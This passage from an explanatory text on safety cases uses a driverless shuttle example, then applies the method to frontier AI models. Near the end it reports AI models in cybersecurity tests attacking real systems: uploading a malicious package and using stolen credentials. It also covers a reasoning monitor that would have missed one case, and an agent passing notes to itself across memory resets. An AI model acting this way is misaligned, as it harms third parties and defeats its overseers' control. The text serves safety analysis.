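A better approach is to assume that the assistant has given a wrong approval and ask what happens next. R7 requires the shuttle to check its path again before it moves. Engineers can send it hundreds of wrong approvals on a test track, with dummies in different positions, and count how often it doesn't move. This supports a design argument that doesn't depend on the unknown error rate. If the path check is unreliable, the operator should improve it or stop assistants from overriding the detector.

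Drills can provide data on more common errors. If assistants wrongly approve 3 of 200 staged scenes, the 1.5% error rate is too high to ignore, even if the staged scenes are harder than normal work. The result can show which camera views cause trouble, but it doesn't justify a claim about errors that occur once in 100,000 approvals.

### Cost and proportionality

The operator can't give every hazard the same attention. Rail companies may set aside a hazard when its risk is so small that no further measure would be reasonable. The Office of Rail and Road gives a paper cut and a meteorite strike as examples, but expects companies to set aside few hazards in this way.

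Small risks can also add up. Suppose the shuttle team dismisses 300 hazards to pedestrians, each causing 10⁻¹⁰ serious injuries per hour. Together they would cause 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, nearly a third of the shuttle's target. The EU regulation therefore requires companies to check that the risks they dismiss, taken together, stay within a defined share of the total. Companies must also record each dismissed risk and explain the decision.

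The full rail process is compulsory only for significant changes. The company judges significance by the worst credible consequence, the novelty and complexity of the change, and whether the company can monitor and reverse it. It must also count earlier changes that it judged not significant, so it can't avoid the process by splitting a large change into small ones. For a minor change, British companies can use a shorter version without an independent assessment. By the same criteria, a new seat cover for the shuttles would need a short note, but a new pedestrian detector would need the full process.

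Industry bodies worry that the rail method could become too burdensome. In EIM's *Sector letter to DG MOVE on ERA CSM Review Vision Document* (2025), rail associations opposed extending it to cybersecurity, workplace safety and environmental risks, and asked for a simpler process so that more companies would use it. According to Michiels and Spanhoff's *CSM Review vision document* (2025), the EU Agency for Railways also wants to simplify the method where possible. But someone would still have to analyse the hazards in any subject the method leaves out, such as the possibility that an attacker could send false approvals to the shuttles.

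Aviation regulators have faced the same tension. EASA (2025) expects SORA 2.5 to reduce the evidence needed for most flights within the pilot's sight. The agency also removed detailed cybersecurity requirements from the international version of SORA because it considered them disproportionate, but it still recommends checking for cybersecurity weaknesses, particularly above level III.

For the shuttles, the cost of evidence differs greatly between arguments. If running a shuttle costs €20 an hour, the 30 million hours of driving needed to confirm the R3 target would cost €600 million. Staging 150 encounters to test the backup might cost €150,000, at €1,000 per encounter. The staged tests wouldn't prove the whole claim, but they would test the assumption that matters most to the estimate. The operator should pay for these tests before refining the failure rate of the lidar's power supply,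 which hardly affects the result.

Adding a safety measure is sometimes easier than gathering evidence that it isn't needed. Slowing the shuttles to walking pace beside parked vans might add two minutes to each trip. The town could try this next week, while a study to justify the higher speed might take a year.

Compliance is often the easiest argument to make because other people have already written the rule and designed the tests. That is a good reason to choose it when the rule covers the hazard, but it doesn't justify using the brake standard for the detector. A shuttle with covered cameras can pass the brake tests, so passing them is no evidence that the detector works.

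## Joining the arguments into one case

The shuttle operator now has an argument for each of its eight requirements, but the town has to judge a single claim, that the service is safe enough to carry passengers on the town route. The eight requirements support this claim only if they cover every hazard in the hazard record, if the shuttles can meet them all at once, and if the remaining risks add up to a tolerable total. None of the eight arguments addresses these conditions. For example, R3 limits injuries to pedestrians, so the operator could meet it and still have no limit on injuries to cyclists or passengers.

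### Six arguments under one top claim

Loba and colleagues derived a structure for the whole case from published guidance and from their own experience of writing and assessing safety cases. Their top claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They prefer this wording to "the vehicle is safe" because some readers take "safe" to mean zero risk, which no vehicle on a public road can achieve. Six arguments support the claim:

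| Argument | What it has to show | Example for the shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The vehicle meets its acceptance criteria within its operational design domain | The estimated injury rate and the tests of the backup |
| Process | The organisation is capable of developing and running a safe vehicle | Staff training, safety culture and update procedures |
| Compliance | The company follows the binding laws | The clauses of the EU regulation, each with its evidence |
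| Conformance | The company chose suitable standards and follows them | The reasons for using the bus-door code |
| Context | An outsider can understand the rest of the case | The route, the operational design domain and the meaning of "waiting" |
| Soundness | The argument itself deserves trust | Independent reviews and a search for counterarguments |

The product argument uses two kinds of acceptance criteria. A global criterion, such as R3's target of 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, applies to the fleet's overall statistics. A scenario-based criterion applies to one situation, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. The operator needs both, because a good overall rate can hide one very dangerous situation, and a list of well-tested situations can omit one that nobody thought of. The operator has to define each criterion, show that the shuttles meet it, and keep checking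 after the service opens.

The context argument prevents misunderstandings. For example, the shuttle team knows that its backup is a simple lidar monitor that reacts only to objects on the path, but an assessor who reads "backup" might imagine a second pedestrian detector that also watches the kerb.

The soundness argument is a form of confidence argument, so it concerns the safety case rather than the shuttle. In it, the team explains how it looked for weaknesses in its own reasoning. The team can also attach a short justification to a single link in the claim tree, such as why tests with dummies are relevant to living pedestrians.

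Loba and colleagues place compliance and conformance under the process argument because laws and standards help determine whether a development process is adequate. This placement is awkward for R1, the speed limit, because speed logs are product evidence. The operator could keep the logs in the product argument and refer to them from the compliance argument, so that an assessor can find them from either argument.

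The structure comes from a project on driverless trucks, for which the team built a detailed model of the argument. The project shows that engineers can fill in the structure for a real vehicle. Nobody has yet shown that it helps assessors find more mistakes than another structure would, and Loba and colleagues accept that any choice of structure is partly subjective.

### Meeting a limit and doing what is practicable

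The case for a learned component can also split near the top into two claims about acceptable risk. One is that the component's failure rate is below a numerical limit, with a stated level of confidence. The other is that its developers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Each claim has its own argument and evidence.

Neither claim is enough alone. The best available sign reader might still miss one stop sign in 200, which is too many for a driverless car. A sign reader can also meet its numerical limit even though its developers left out a cheap improvement that would have prevented half of the remaining misses.

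Separating the claims clarifies what each phase of development contributes. The specification supports both claims, because it defines the task, the conditions and the limit. While the developers train the detector and study its errors, they gather evidence only for the claim about practicability. The final test supports only the numerical claim, and it needs representative data that nobody used for training or tuning. If the detector fails and the developers use the results to improve it, the next final test needs new data. Service data support both claims, since they can reveal possible improvements and show whether the conditions still match those of the test.

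The operator can also require more confidence for a more critical function. If it accepts only a one in 10,000 chance of approving a detector whose miss rate is at the limit p, the number of failure-free encounters needed rises from 3/p to about 9.2/p. For a limit of 10⁻⁴, the fleet would need about 92,000 encounters, which would take nearly eight years instead of two and a half.

The developers can support the claim about practicability by logging what each measure cost and achieved. If three successive batches of new training images reduced the misses by 20%, 4% and 1%, the developers would have a reason to stop adding images. They would still have to ask whether a different measure, such as a better camera, would achieve more.

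### Sufficient, necessary and confidence-building arguments

In a safety case diagram, the same kind of line connects every branch to its parent claim, but branches can support that claim in different ways. An assessor can distinguish these ways by removing one branch and checking what support remains for the claim.

Sometimes a claim is still supported after one of its arguments fails. Suppose a shuttle is claimed never to drive faster than 32 km/h. Tests of the speed control support this, and so does a calculation showing that the motor can't turn fast enough to exceed that speed in its only gear. Each argument is enough on its own, so if an engineer finds a bug in the speed control, the calculation still supports the claim.

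The claim for R4, the safe stop in heavy rain, fails if any branch is missing. The shuttle has to detect the rain, choose a stopping place, see people on the way there and brake on a wet road, and excellent brakes don't make up for a broken rain sensor.

A calibration certificate for the rain gauge used in the tests gives the assessor more reason to believe the test results, though it doesn't itself show that any shuttle stops. If the certificate turns out to have expired, the shuttle may be as safe as before, but the operator has to check the gauge and perhaps repeat the tests.

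Mistaking necessary arguments for sufficient ones makes a case look much stronger than it is. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that each of the shuttle's eight requirements is met. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all eight are met is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If the assessor doesn't know how the doubts are related, the probability could be as low as 60%, which is 100% minus eight times 5%. To be sure of reaching 95% for all eight in that case, the assessor would need about 99.4% for each.

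The operator should therefore write down how the main and supporting arguments for each requirement combine. For R1 and R3, both arguments are necessary, so the claim fails if the supporting design argument fails.

### Shared evidence and false independence

Two sufficient arguments give the most reassurance when they can't both be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if half of that 10% comes from one shared assumption, the chance is at least 5%. The calculation is much like the one for the detector and its backup, with two arguments in place of two safeguards.

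The shuttle team might test its detector on a track and also replay recordings from the town. Even if the two results agree, both may be too favourable. For example, the same contractor might have supplied the dummies for the track and labelled the people in the recordings, and overlooked people in long dark coats both times.

Official approvals can share evidence too. In November, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* that ten EU countries had approved Tesla's driver assistance system, nine of them by adopting the Dutch vehicle authority's decision. Counting these as ten separate assessments would greatly overstate the evidence, because a mistake in the Dutch assessment could affect all ten approvals.

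Shared doubts have the opposite effect on necessary arguments. If the same weakness accounted for all of the 5% doubt about each of the eight requirements, the probability that all eight are met would be 95%, not 66%. But a single discovery could then overturn the entire case.

To find such links, the operator can list the data, tools, people and assumptions behind each branch and look for entries that appear more than once. The street lights would appear under R2 and R3, and the rain sensor under R3 and R4 if the injury estimate assumes that shuttles don't drive in heavy rain. Sharing is often sensible because it avoids paying for duplicate tests, but the operator can't count the same evidence twice.

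### Repairing the missed-pedestrian estimate

With a β of 5%, the shuttles' estimated rate of serious pedestrian injuries is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the target. The operator doesn't know β well, so it looks for a measure that works even when the detector and the backup both fail. It decides to lower the speed to 15 km/h on the crowded stretch around the market.

Suppose nearly all dangerous encounters happen on that stretch, and the lower speed cuts the probability that a collision causes a serious injury from 0.2 to 0.05. The new rate is:

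0.2 × 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.05 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is half the target and means one serious injury in about 330 years instead of 82. The estimate also depends less on β. At the old speed the shuttles met the target only if β was at most 2.4%, but now they meet it with β up to 9.9%, which covers almost the whole range of 1% to 10% in the industrial scoring method. The result may be slightly better still, because a shuttle needs only about 4 metres to stop from 15 km/h, so the backup should stop it in time for some people it would have hit before.

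In exchange, the safety case needs several new claims:

- **Design:** every shuttle keeps to 15 km/h on the crowded stretch. Track tests and speed logs can show this.
- **Injury probability:** one collision in 20 at this speed causes a serious injury. The figure has to reflect the people who use the market, many of whom may be elderly.
- **Location:** most dangerous encounters happen where the lower speed applies. The target allows up to 32% of them to happen at the old speed.
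- **Procedure:** the map that tells the shuttles where to slow down stays current.

The procedure is the easiest of these to neglect. If the market moves to the station square for two weeks in December, the crowd moves too, and a shuttle with the old map drives through it at full speed. The operator could have one person enter each change from the town's events calendar and another check it. To guard against missed updates, a shuttle could drive at 15 km/h everywhere unless someone has confirmed its map that day. This would not protect people if someone confirmed a wrong map.

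The same map contains the legal speed limits, so R1 and R3 share a possible cause of failure. A corrupted map could make a shuttle break the law and raise the risk of injury at the same time. The hazard record should list the map under both requirements.

The change also affects numbers elsewhere in the case. A slower shuttle spends more of each hour in the crowd, which may increase the number of dangerous encounters. If they rose from 0.2 to 0.3 per hour, the injury rate would be 7.6 × 10⁻⁸, still below the target. But the expected number of collisions would be about 10⁻⁶ per hour, above the limit of 4 × 10⁻⁷ in the original budget for collisions between 10 and 30 km/h. That limit is based on the assumption that one in five of these collisions causes a serious injury. The operator can create a separate class for collisions at the new speed, but must check that total light injuries stay within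 their own budget.

Even when the risk meets the target, the operator has to show that it is as low as reasonably practicable. At the new rate, the fleet would cause about 0.03 serious pedestrian injuries in ten years. Extra lidars costing €100,000 could prevent at most 0.03 injuries in that time, which works out to at least €3.3 million per injury prevented. The operator might reasonably reject the lidars, but it would be harder to justify refusing to move two parking bays away from a crossing.

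### Tesla and the speed limit

Slowing the shuttles down reduces the risk and keeps them within the law. Compliance and risk reduction can conflict in other cases, and a dispute over Tesla's driver assistance system has forced European authorities to decide how to treat a system whose design allows it to break a traffic rule.

Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers the car on city streets and motorways while a driver supervises. The Dutch vehicle authority approved it in April 2026. Its Speed Offset function lets the driver choose how far the car may exceed the speed limit. On 30 April the Swedish Transport Administration recommended that the EU's vehicle committee vote against the system unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed the limit, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding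 Concerns* (2026). The agency argued that automated systems that systematically break speed limits could undermine both the law and the expected safety benefits of automation.

The Danish road authority replied to such concerns by saying that the driver is fully responsible, including for the speed. An Estonian official said that speeding was still a concern, but that Estonia had approved the system because the driver is ultimately responsible. In a safety case, both countries would be assigning the requirement to obey the speed limit to the driver. Sweden's transport administration wants the system to meet it as well. Holding the driver responsible settles who is to blame for speeding, but a pedestrian's injuries don't depend on who chose the speed. An operator of driverless shuttles couldn't use this answer, because the shuttles have no driver to hold responsible.

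In September the European Transport Safety Council took a stricter legal view, calling on the European Commission and member states to reject two speed-related functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). Germany's transport minister, however, supported fast approval across the EU, as Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*. According to 凤凰网, Germany's conditions were a new name and a maximum margin of 10%.

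On 3 November the Dutch authority approved cutting Tesla FSD's speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin also resets to zero each time the car starts, so a driver who wants to speed has to choose it again.

A simple calculation shows that the cut removes most, but not all, of the danger added by exceeding 30 km/h. Suppose a car with a reaction time of one second brakes at 8 m/s² and can just stop in time for a child when travelling at 30 km/h. At 45 km/h, the old maximum on a 30 km/h street, the car would have barely begun to brake when it reached the child and would hit at nearly 45 km/h. At 33 km/h, the new maximum, it would hit at about 19 km/h.

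Tesla could defend the remaining 10% by arguing that a car moving with the traffic causes less overtaking and fewer rear-end collisions. This is plausible on a motorway where most drivers exceed the limit, but much less plausible on a street with children. The argument would need separate data for each type of road, and the data behind the Dutch approval are not public.

The dispute was still open in early December. The committee had met twice without voting and had postponed its next meeting to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs support from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission had confirmed that Tesla must make further changes first. The Danish road authority expects that if the committee rejects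 the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it will also end.

### Waymo and the school buses

Tesla designed its system to allow speeding, whereas Waymo's cars broke the law by mistake. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign out, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 similar violations by early December.

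Waymo pointed to its low rate of pedestrian injuries, but in December 2025 it filed a software recall for more than 3,000 cars. It had already updated the software in November. The Austin district reported further violations after the update, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

No one was hurt in the violations that led to the recall, so they didn't affect Waymo's injury statistics. The lack of injuries is only weak evidence that passing a school bus is harmless. If 20 passes cause no injury, the exact version of the rule of three excludes only injury probabilities above about 14% per pass. Waymo's overall injury rate doesn't tell us much about this risk, since its cars spend very little of their time next to stopped school buses. A car could be much safer than a human driver in general and still be more dangerous in this situation.

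A recall based on a pattern of behaviour therefore makes sense even for a company with good overall numbers. The continued violations also show the need for separate evidence that a repair is sufficient. The equivalent for the shuttles would be a retrained detector that still misses some hooded pedestrians after the manufacturer has declared the problem solved.

### Can lower risk justify breaking a rule?

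People who answer yes can point out that traffic rules are a means to safety. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a child has done the right thing, and few people would want a shuttle to stay in its lane and hit the child. Rule-makers also can't foresee every situation. If a fallen tree blocks the lane for three hours, a shuttle that refuses to cross the line may cause a queue into a busy junction. And if automated cars prevented many deaths, keeping them off the road because of occasional minor violations could lead to more deaths.

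The opposing case starts with other people's reliance on the rules. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus is dangerous partly because a child stepping out in front of the bus expects traffic to stop. A company may also break a rule for its own benefit, for example to save its passengers time, while people outside the car bear the added risk. And a design team's decision about the software can make thousands of cars break the same rule every day, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car.

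A company would also struggle to show that breaking a rule lowers the risk. It would have to compare two rates of rare accidents, and the shuttle fleet would need 500 years to confirm even one of them. Without that comparison, the company would only be guessing that breaking the rule is safer.

The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a single measure of overall risk can't capture what people mean by safety. They treat safety as several constraints that a vehicle must satisfy. It should cause no more harm overall than human drivers do, and it should not shift risk onto vulnerable people, drive negligently or disregard traffic law. A good result on one constraint doesn't make up for a failure on another. On this view, Waymo's low injury rate was relevant to one constraint, and the school bus violations showed that it failed others.

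A strict set of constraints may be impossible to satisfy. Because of the fallen tree, the shuttle must either cross a solid line or obstruct traffic, and a rule against ever shifting risk could block a vehicle that makes nearly everyone safer. Constraints therefore need exceptions and an order of priority. Britain's legal test, an acceptably low risk of committing an infraction, already leaves some room for exceptions. Someone still has to state each exception in advance and give reasons for it, and a low average risk isn't a sufficient defence.

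Breaking a rule is easier to justify in an emergency than as a routine setting. In an emergency, the danger is immediate, the lawful action would clearly cause more harm, and the violation ends when the danger does. Tesla's speed margin meets none of these conditions, since the driver selects it before any danger arises and the lawful alternative is to drive more slowly.

The shuttle operator can apply the same distinction to a delivery van that has broken down beside a solid line. The shuttle may cross the line at once if that is the only way to avoid hitting someone, and the operator reviews the recording afterwards. The operator needs permission from the road authority to pass the van merely to stay on schedule. The operator could request a written exemption that sets a maximum speed, requires a clear view of the oncoming lane and names the places where it applies. The manoeuvre would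 then be lawful, and the safety case would need a design argument that the shuttle keeps to those conditions. If the authority refuses, the shuttle has to wait behind the van and the operator has to allow for the delay.

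## Using the three arguments for general-purpose AI models

The shuttle operator can describe its route, search it for hazards and test the shuttles on it, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model has no single setting to examine in this way. People may use the same model to write software, summarise medical records or plan a holiday. Some let it work for hours as an agent, which means it uses tools and takes actions without a person approving each step. Researchers call the most capable general-purpose models frontier models.

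Suppose the operator adds a general-purpose model to its remote assistance centre, to talk to passengers when a storm stops all 20 shuttles. The operator can analyse this use much as it analysed the door interlock. One hazard is that the model tells a passenger to get out on the side facing traffic. The model's developer may never have heard of the shuttles, and has to consider millions of other users, including some who want help with a cyberattack. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the operator's task downstream safety, because it concerns AI in a particular setting, and the developer's task upstream safety, because it concerns a model's capabilities apart from any setting.

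Lee and colleagues give several reasons why traditional safety cases fit general-purpose AI models poorly. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Evaluators often have no certified system to compare it with, so they can argue only that it is no worse than whatever people used before. Companies that build products on a model may also have no control over its updates. For the shuttles, this would undermine R8, the ban on untested software, because the developer could change the assistance centre's model without anyone there installing anything. The operator would need a contract that fixes the model's version, or tests that it can repeat every day.

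### Laws and codes for frontier developers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful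 human oversight, or a loss of control over the model. Before releasing a model, these developers must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. These laws may not last in their present form, because a draft federal bill would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

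The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for products. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, have had to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists large-scale harm from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control among these risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, require safety measures, fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover and order the model's withdrawal, though it prefers to begin with technical discussions.

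Most large developers use a voluntary Code of Practice to meet these duties. The Commission and the member states accept the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). A developer that follows it therefore uses a conformance argument to support a compliance argument. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed by the time enforcement began. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must demonstrate compliance in another way.

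### Why a company's own framework is weaker evidence

SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding, but the company decides what to promise. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

A claim that a model complies with its developer's framework is weaker than the claim for R1, where a public authority set the speed limit and the shuttle operator can't change it. Under SB 53, developers write their own frameworks and can make material changes as long as they publish and justify them within 30 days. If the shuttle operator could set and raise its own speed limit in the same way, speed logs could prove that the shuttles always obeyed the limit, but not that the limit was safe.

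Buhl and colleagues say that the safety case must justify the framework itself, by explaining why a developer that follows it avoids unacceptable risk. For example, if the framework allows release whenever a model scores below a certain level on a test of biological knowledge, the developer has to explain why models that score below that level are safe to release.

There is a good argument for letting developers write their own rules at this stage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies have much of the technical expertise, and that fixed rules written too early could entrench ineffective policies. SB 53 requires companies to disclose evidence that later laws can draw on, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. It also forbids materially false statements about how a company follows its framework. These provisions make a company's claim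 that it follows its framework easier to trust, but that claim still isn't about outcomes.

Under the European Code, signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed, according to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm BCLP explains that signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting the model on the market. Because the Commission can test the model and demand further measures, a developer that chose very lenient criteria might have to defend them to the Commission.

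### Safeguards, limited access and staged release

In a design argument for a frontier model, the developer identifies the measures that prevent misuse or unwanted behaviour and shows that they work together. The Code's examples include filtering training data, changing how the model behaves and giving access to it in stages. Developers also use classifiers, which are smaller programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

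The order of preference from earlier sections still applies. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data comes closest to removing the hazard, although the model may infer some of it from harmless sources. A classifier is a technical safeguard. A person who reviews suspicious conversations the next day can only prevent further offences by the same user.

Limited access reduces the number of people who could exploit a weakness. A developer might first give a model with strong hacking skills to a few hundred security researchers, who can repair the flaws it finds, then to known companies and finally to the public. For each stage, the developer should state in the safety case what result would stop further release. The developer also needs a way to withdraw the model. It can do this within hours if it runs the model on its own computers. But if it publishes the model's weights, the learned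 numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards.

Incident response needs the same kind of evidence as the shuttle's remote assistance. Someone has to notice the problem, have the authority to shut the model down and act in time. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds and the monitoring system takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm, the agent will have taken 180 actions before the alarm.

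### The test environments that were not sealed

In 2026 four of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The design claim was that the tests couldn't harm anyone because the test environments had no internet access.

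That assumption was false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open without the knowledge of Anthropic or Irregular, the company that built the environments. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.

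Anthropic's mistaken belief that the environments were sealed also weakened a second safeguard, because it led Anthropic to tell the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. This may have made the models more likely to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The open connection and the false instruction were a common-cause failure, since both followed from the same unchecked assumption.

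In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised this view in September after a longer investigation, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that the models pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. An argument that relied on the model's training as a backup to the sealed environment would therefore also have failed.

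Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A model and its monitor can therefore fail for the same reason, as can the shuttle's detector and its lidar backup.

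In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that no access exists. A monitor should end any test in which the model goes beyond its permitted scope. An escape attempt is much better evidence that the environment is sealed than a configuration file, because the attempt can reveal a way out.

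SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report these incidents. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Nobody was reported hurt, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. A developer could therefore comply fully with the reporting rule even if an important safety assumption was false.

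### Hazard analysis inside an AI company

A systematic hazard search can expose such assumptions before anyone relies on them. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, some frontier developers' frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic method. The 2025 study applied STPA to an AI agent that helps with research inside its developer's company. STPA is the search for unsafe commands used earlier for the shuttle's brakes. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and the analysis aims to prevent the theft of confidential code.

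The analysis looked at the commands that pass between the agent, its monitors, the human auditor and the team that can shut it down. It found several ways in which the safeguards could fail:

- The team shuts the agent down too late after an attempted theft.
- A reset of the agent's memory doesn't work, so information carries over to the next task.
- The auditor approves a malicious piece of work as trustworthy.
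- The agent stores notes in local files and reads them after a reset.

The last problem could arise even if every part worked as designed. The reset clears the agent's memory and the file system lets the agent save its work, but the agent can use the saved files to pass messages to itself across resets. A test of either part alone would be unlikely to reveal this.

The study concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured search may miss, and suggests using it alongside capability tests. It demonstrated STPA on a published scenario, so it doesn't show how many more hazards a company would find in practice. To indicate the effort required, it cites a Google pilot on service reliability in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if corrected in advance, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

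*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to how a company makes decisions. It modelled a typical frontier developer from public documents and looked for missing responsibilities. The documents named someone who could expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who could restrict it. They also didn't name anyone responsible for reporting incidents. A company may have assigned these duties internally, but an outside assessor would have no evidence of it.

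### Capability thresholds and missing failure rates

Frontier developers rarely have failure rates like those the shuttle operator used for R3, so they mostly compare a model's capabilities with thresholds. A threshold might be the ability to give a non-expert substantial help with a biological weapon. If a model is below the threshold, the developer argues that it can't cause the harm even if someone tries to misuse it. Otherwise, the developer has to show that the safeguards are sufficient.

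The threshold needs a margin because people find better ways to use a model after its release. The margin in Buhl and colleagues' 2024 example covers one year of improvements in prompts and supporting software. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

A capability test also gives limited information about rare successes. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 300 attempts. By the rule of three, this rules out success rates above 1% for those tasks and prompts, with 95% confidence. If users then made a million similar attempts, up to 10,000 successes would be consistent with the test. Skilled attackers could succeed more often, since they choose their prompts deliberately and keep trying until something works.

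It is hard to calculate a failure rate even from real incidents. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. It found a seventh run in August. A broader search of roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds then found no other cases as severe, which makes the rate about one in 69 million. As with the shuttle's backup, the useful number is a conditional probability, in this case the probability that a model attacks a real system when it has the chance. Neither rate measures this, and it is the hardest number to measure. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, but Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

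Targets are easier to set than to confirm. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year for events with at least 1,000 deaths. Confirming it would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

A risk model can combine smaller pieces of evidence instead. Carlucci and colleagues describe how SaferAI, a research organisation, did this in a 2025 study of AI-assisted cyberattacks. SaferAI divided an attack into steps, estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities into an overall risk. It took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and based its estimates partly on decades of records of real attacks.

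Small errors in estimating how much a model helps at each step of an attack can produce a large error in the estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose a hypothetical attack has five steps, and an attacker who has completed the earlier steps has a 50% chance of completing the next. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If an expert estimates that a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the total becomes 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the true figure is 70%, the total is about 17%, roughly twice the expert's estimate. The developer should therefore publish the range as well as the best estimate.

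Carlucci and colleagues think this method doesn't yet work for loss of control over an AI system. Researchers have no agreed list of steps that lead to it, no catastrophic cases to count and no mature tests of how likely a model is to act against its developer. A precise number would therefore mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever chose the inputs.

### Combining upstream and downstream arguments

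The shuttle operator can't rely on the developer's safety case alone, since the developer hasn't studied stranded passengers. Nor can the operator examine everything the model might do. Habli and colleagues' BIG argument connects the two kinds of work. The name stands for balanced, integrated and grounded: the argument weighs safety against other values, joins the technical and social sides, and builds on established safety engineering. It has four parts, which could look like this for the shuttle service:

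| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Trade-offs between safety and other values | Recording passengers' calls helps investigations but reduces privacy |
| System safety | Hazards and controls in the whole service | The model can talk to passengers but can't open the doors |
| Purpose-specific model | AI trained for one task | The pedestrian detector's data and tests |
| General-purpose model | Capabilities, safeguards and outside tests | Evidence that the model resists attempts to make it ignore its instructions |

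This division shows where a general claim about a model depends on the model's surroundings. Even a model with detailed biological knowledge doesn't cause an attack unless someone also has the intent and the materials. For the shuttles, denying the model access to the door controls may improve safety more than slightly improving the model.

Lee and colleagues' 2026 taxonomy helps with the individual links. It classifies claims as assertion-based, constraint-based or capability-based, and arguments as demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based or normative. Evidence can come from experiments, a model's internal mechanisms, comparisons, experts, formal methods, field data or other models. These categories can overlap. Normative arguments roughly match compliance and conformance, risk-based arguments include quantitative hazard analysis, and a design argument may be demonstrative or causal.

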